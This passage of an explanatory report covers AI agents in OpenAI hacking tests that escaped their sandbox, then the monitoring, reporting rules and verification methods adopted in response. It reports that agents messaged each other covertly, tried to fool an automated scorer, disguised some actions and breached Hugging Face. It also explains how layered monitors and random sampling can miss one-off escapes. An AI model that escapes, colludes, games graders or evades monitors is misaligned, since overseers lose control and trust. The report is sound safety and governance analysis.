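| Agents in these tests couldn't reach the internet | They got online through unknown flaws in a shared internal service |
| Agents working on separate tasks couldn't communicate | They had been leaving each other messages in that service since May |
| Repairs on 5 and 6 July made it safe to resume testing | Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
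| Monitoring should concentrate on internal coding and major training runs, which seemed riskiest | The break-in came from evaluations, where OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running |

The tests added to the problem. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that rarely gave up kept looking for other ways to pass.

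### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. Agents in a training run first used the shared service to get online on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed both unauthorised internet access and the messages. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking tests and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop.

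On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They made repairs, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the messages or understand their significance.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators did not find stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files until after a new alert on 19 July. The investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, 55 days after agents had first used the service to get online.

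Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Its staff had the evidence but apparently no rule requiring them to act on it. A rule that one unauthorised connection stops the work until someone has re-examined the sandbox could have prompted a response in May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

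### What the outside investigators found

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though some had recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them.

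Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if they concern different records. But the investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. An independent assessor should settle this, because monitoring depends on accurate records.

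OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, excluding the earlier incidents in training and the planned repairs. The investigators therefore didn't assess why the warnings in May had so little effect or whether the new safeguards were adequate. They admit that, in some judgement calls while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

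### The new monitoring and its numbers

OpenAI responded by monitoring far more of its internal work. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) describes the system's four layers:

1. Cheap detectors scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns.
2. A second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
3. An AI investigator goes through the agent's full history.
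4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares that history with network records before alerting a person.

The lightweight first-layer detectors may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the second layer. If the detectors always miss a certain action, a single occurrence has a 5% chance of reaching the second layer, while 20 occurrences have about a 64% chance that at least one does. Random checks are therefore better at finding repeated misbehaviour than one-off events, even though a single escape can do a great deal of damage.

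OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring's computing overhead at 20%, but that figure applies only to the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company didn't reveal how much of its total computing that work uses. If it used half, the overall overhead would be about 10%.

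OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work, so the process could take an hour. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several groups of servers, so an hour would have been fast enough, but it might not be for a quicker model. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

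OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, reports how the new system performed on a recording of the July incident. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

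These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. Replaying a known incident is also an easier test than catching a new one, because OpenAI knew what the monitors had to find and the recorded agents couldn't react to being watched. OpenAI had already adjusted a monitor during its August investigation to recognise the behaviour seen in July.

The 30-minute figure also depends on what counts as the escape. An alert about 30 hours before the breach would have come on the night of 9 July or the next morning, but according to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website early on 8 July.

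The system's response to the network escape on 20 September is better evidence, because that escape was real and new. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one case, and an escape that the system missed might never have been discovered. OpenAI also tests the system with simulated attacks. The share of these attacks that it catches would be more informative than the speed of one success, especially if outsiders designed the attacks and the staff on duty didn't know they were coming.

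### Which incidents companies must report

Even a company that detects every incident may prefer to keep some of them quiet. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice therefore set deadlines for telling the authorities:

| Regime | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with one | 15 days after discovery |
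| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery |
| California | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Any of these, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
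| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. Under the EU Code, the company must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

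It is hard to say whether the Hugging Face break-in met California's definition. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so the incident would have to qualify as deception. The state could argue that it does, because the agents tried to fool the scorer and disguise their actions during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that this didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

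The EU's cyberattack category fits the incident much better. But the reporting duty applies to developers of models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The released model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without its usual safeguards.

Both regimes focus on serious harm, so they would probably have missed the early warnings. The events in May caused no injury or major damage, but a report then might have been more useful than one in late July.

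### What OpenAI discloses voluntarily

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a policy for smaller incidents in which a model's behaviour conflicts with its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12. Complex cases are likely to include the most serious incidents, but OpenAI set no deadline for publishing them, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

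The policy came after outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode but hadn't disclosed it because, it said, the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. This explanation shows that disclosure can depend heavily on how an incident is defined and who applies the definition.

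OpenAI published six cases with the policy, the oldest from October 2025. It said the list was incomplete and shouldn't be taken as evidence of how often models misbehave. Two months later, California alleged in its lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted to the state that agents escaped the company's control more than 80 times in tests. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state claims this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

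The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid dozens of serious incidents, since the 80 may include brief, harmless escapes and the state has an interest in a large number. But outsiders can't tell how many were trivial, and they can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty escapes in 1,000 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in 10 million. A useful disclosure would give the total number of incidents by severity and the number of tests, even if the company described only a few incidents in detail.

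### Learning from near misses

Aviation began collecting reports of near misses after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

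The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes what it learns. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear it than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

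Frontier AI has no established voluntary reporting system with the same protection as aviation's, and copying aviation's wouldn't be simple. So few companies develop frontier AI that a report could identify the company even without names. Penalties are also harder to waive, because the person reporting a flawed sandbox may work for the company that neglected it. The waiver could cover employees but not their employer. As in aviation, voluntary reports wouldn't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people don't report it.

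Such a system might still have helped in May. The team that noticed the agents' messages may not have thought anyone was breaking the law, but they had seen something odd that needed to reach people who would understand why it mattered.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissed researchers

Whistleblower protection is for employees who believe that their company is breaking the law or endangering the public and won't stop. Under SB 53, staff who work on the most serious risks can report such concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and a frontier developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the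 same without the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only people whose job is to manage these risks, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside assessors. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

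OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who it says improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. The dismissals show why the list of recipients matters. A company can have good reasons to enforce limits on sharing, because it is unlikely to open its systems to assessors if its staff ignore the agreed terms.

The researchers are in dispute with the company, and California separately alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. In response to the lawsuit as a whole, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

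Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared, whom they shared it with, and whether they had reason to think this was allowed. If they passed safety concerns to outside assessors, SB 53 would probably not protect them, even though assessors may understand the problem better than an official would. A developer and its assessors could close this gap by agreeing in writing that staff may raise safety concerns with the assessors in confidence, provided the assessors don't disclose trade secrets. Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is nearly the opposite, because Apollo must notify OpenAI before talking to unapproved staff.

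## Mathematical proof and hardware-based verification

Testing and monitoring can miss anything that doesn't happen while someone is looking. OpenAI, for instance, had tested its sandbox before agents found a way out. A mathematical proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody thought to try. Records from computer chips can show what a developer computed, even to people who don't trust the developer. Both methods can give more confidence than a test, but only in fairly narrow claims.

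### A proof about a water tank

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety. They point out that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. Their proposal has three components:

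- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification whenever the world model is correct, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The verifier can check the AI system's outputs, so nobody has to understand how the system works. Another AI could search for the proof, since a short program can check a finished proof.

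For example, a controller might have to keep the water level in a tank from rising above 5 metres. It reads the level every minute and shuts the inlet if the level is above 4.5 metres. Otherwise, it may leave the inlet open for the next minute. The world model assumes that the reading is exact, that the inlet shuts instantly, and that an open inlet raises the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute.

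The proof starts with any reading of 4.7 metres or less:

1. If the level is 4.5 metres or less, it can reach at most 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 metres by the next reading.
2. If the level is between 4.5 and 4.7 metres, the inlet is shut and the level can't rise.

In both cases the next reading is also 4.7 metres or less, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. A tank that starts at or below 4.7 metres therefore never exceeds that level, which no amount of testing could establish.

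But if the sensor reads 0.4 metres too low, the controller can leave the inlet open when the real level is 4.9 metres, and the water can reach 5.1. The proof is valid, but its model of the tank is wrong. The engineers could allow for sensor errors of up to 0.3 metres, because 4.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 5. They would still need to think of a stuck valve and heavy rain.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per minute, a year has 525,600 steps, so an ε of one in a million means the tank is safe all year with a probability of at least 59%. Raising that lower bound to 99% would require an ε of about 1 in 52 million.

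The real probability may be higher, since a wrong model doesn't always cause a flood. But someone has to justify the value of ε. By the 3/p rule for testing, observing one tank for nearly six years without an error in the model would support a value of 1 in a million, and supporting 1 in 52 million would take about 300 years. The proof removes doubt about the controller but not about the tank. Engineers can reduce the danger with a second sensor that checks the model's assumptions during operation and a backup that shuts the inlet when those assumptions fail.

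### Can anyone specify the world?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the physical and social world is too complex to describe as precisely as a proof requires. For example, a developer might want to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could ban something easier to define, such as instructions that name certain chemicals, but a capable system might still produce harmful answers that satisfy the rule.

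People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. If the range is too narrow, the guarantee fails when someone acts outside it. If it's too wide, the proof may be impossible. For example, nobody can prove that a moving car will never hit a pedestrian if the model lets pedestrians leap in front of it at any moment.

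One of their three replies to the general objection is to include uncertainty in the model, as in the calculation for the tank, though this can leave a guarantee too weak to be useful. Another is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's own model of the world could also be accurate without people being able to read or check it.

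Their third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least requires writing them down. That is true and a good reason to write them down, but it doesn't make the proof's assumptions any more likely to be correct.

The objection is much weaker for narrow systems and software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that provably deny access to anyone without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser's safety still depends on its specification, since a proof about a list of known pathogens wouldn't cover a new one. But biologists can read the list and add to it, which is easier than agreeing on a definition of harm.

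### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

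In November 2025 ARIA abandoned a plan to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the necessary AI. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. ARIA instead put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

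ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, but according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, developers had already made risky AI openly available. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan of the same name in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

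The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. Each team works in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks the results. Ammann cites a good precedent, an American military programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

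Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027, so it will probably finish without a large trial of its original idea. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing too quickly. That is not evidence that the idea would have failed, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a general-purpose AI acting in the physical world.

### Software proofs written by AI

Formal verification means writing down mathematically what a program must do, then proving that it does. Specialists have done this for decades, but the work is slow. The first verified version of CompCert, a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

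AI agents have made the proofs much easier to produce. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify, in four weeks, the software library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed each one. The agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They verified the machine instructions that a processor runs, so the result doesn't depend on a compiler translating the program correctly.

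DeepMind found no new flaws in the parts it analysed. To check that the method could recognise bad code, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the software. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that the system proved the altered version insecure both times. This is reassuring, though the test covered only two known bugs.

People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, so reviewers have much less to check, but a mistake in those lines could undermine the rest. The researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They assumed that the basic cryptographic functions work as described, and they didn't verify the whole app. Tom's Hardware notes that the proof probably wouldn't reveal a tampered version of Signal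 that secretly copied people's messages.

It's unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. DeepMind had a head start because Signal's foundation had already verified smaller portions of the code, and Google won't disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Other projects report similar gains in speed. An AI-assisted proof about a programming language took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, according to Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents translated *CompCert* into Lean in six weeks, although translating a proof is easier than discovering one.

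An agent that can't complete a proof might weaken the specification or add the conclusion as an assumption. The proof checker would accept either change because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer in July. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that prevents such changes by forbidding agents to alter specifications, assumptions or the program during a proof without human approval.

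The most promising use of mathematical proof in AI safety may be to verify the software that confines a model. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in an ordinary internal service, and engineers can specify such a service far better than they can specify a model. But a proof that the service allowed no internet connections might not have covered the messages the agents left for each other there, which someone would have had to include in the specification.

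### How large a network people can verify

Proving properties of a neural network directly is much harder. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call it an open problem despite years of effort. They compared 13 verification tools on standard questions. A typical question is whether an image classifier gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ only slightly from those of a given photo.

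The tools calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce, one layer at a time. These ranges are often too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a crude method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Considering x below and above 0.5 separately narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, tracks how values are related and splits the problem into cases where necessary. But many networks contain units that can be on or off, and splitting on just 100 of them could produce 2^100 cases, or about 10^30.

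One of the competition's benchmarks uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Some openly available language models have around a trillion, over 7,000 times as many. The difference in scope matters even more. A proof about one photo and its near-identical copies doesn't cover other photos, but a safety claim about a chatbot has to cover everything people might type.

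*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking every prompt isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible ten-fragment prompts. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. The task becomes manageable only if the allowed inputs have a structure the verifier can exploit, such as a small set of commands with a fixed grammar.

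The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues award a verifier 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Most of the methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their calculations. The mathematical model can therefore differ from the real system, and a result very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

Developers can get evidence weaker than proof from a large model's internals, as OpenAI does with the detectors in the first layer of its monitoring. An alert from these detectors is a good reason to read what the agent did, but the absence of one is poor evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that researchers can eventually extract the procedures a network has learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

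### Checking what a developer computed

Outsiders can try to verify what a developer did to produce a model, instead of proving how the model will behave. The main methods depend on digital fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from a file or program. If anyone alters the file or program, its fingerprint changes.

| Method | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
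| Tamper-evident log | Each entry contains the fingerprint of the previous one, and an outsider keeps the latest | Nobody has changed the earlier entries | Whether the entries were true and complete to begin with |
| Hardware attestation | A chip takes the fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip | Which program that chip loaded | What other chips ran, and whether the program was safe |
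| Compute accounting | Inspectors compare the recorded work with the capacity of all known chips | Those chips had no time for an undisclosed training run above a set size | Smaller runs and unknown chips |
| Inspection | People count chips, check seals and rerun random parts of the recorded training | The records match the equipment and work at that site | Other sites |

The methods work best together, and the two highest AI Assurance Levels would rely on evidence of this kind. A developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. To rule out a secret training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, inspectors must account for about 97% of the chips' time. They also need to know about every chip, because about 3,200 hidden ones running at full speed for a year could complete such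 a run.

Accounting for the chips' time requires knowing what they were doing, which is difficult if the developer wants to hide it. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers, so a developer could try to pass off one activity as the other.

Attestation would help only if the chips are secure. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false statements about what it had run. A proof can rule out some design faults. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes researchers' proof that a small processor performs the memory operations its specification requires, for any sequence of instructions. lowRISC still advises against relying on a single verification technique. AI chips are far more complex than this processor. A proof about a chip's design also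 wouldn't show that a factory had built it faithfully or that nobody had tampered with the chip later.

Even perfect records of computation can't show that the resulting model is safe. In July 2026, such records would have correctly shown that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its own computers, but they might not have revealed that the agents had escaped. They would be more useful for checking whether a company had really paused training, or had trained a more capable model than it admitted.

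### Verifying an international agreement

Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge partly because competitors might continue if it paused, and OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing what others were doing. Governments that signed an international agreement to limit AI would also need to know whether the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways for governments to show compliance without exposing their secrets.

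The paper proposes up to six layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one layer fails. Some layers are useful because rivals don't trust the same things. A government that trusts a chip's built-in counters can use them to measure how much work the chip does, while one that suspects the chip's designer would also want sensors outside the chip. The paper judges that hardware security is arguably not yet strong enough for this purpose.

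*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible", even if governments need it very soon, as long as they have the political will and the monitored countries participate to some extent. The two assessments are compatible if an early agreement relies more on counting chips and inspecting sites than on attestation, though countries would then have to accept more intrusive visits. However, many of the mechanisms still needed design and prototyping in 2025.

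The same paper warns that verification will get harder as algorithms improve and training spreads across many sites. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. A fixed limit on operations would then allow a model it once prohibited, and developers could train that model at smaller sites that are easier to hide.

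The International Atomic Energy Agency's tracking of nuclear material is an encouraging precedent for tracking AI chips, but inspectors can miss secret programmes. In the 1980s, they checked the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb, and the full programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider access in countries that agreed to it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so AI inspectors could count new ones at the factory, but chips already sold would be harder to trace.

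Models themselves are harder to control than weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy missiles. A developer, however, could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few hard drives. An agreement could limit the chips available to train and run models, but inspectors would have no comparable way to confirm that a prohibited model no longer existed.
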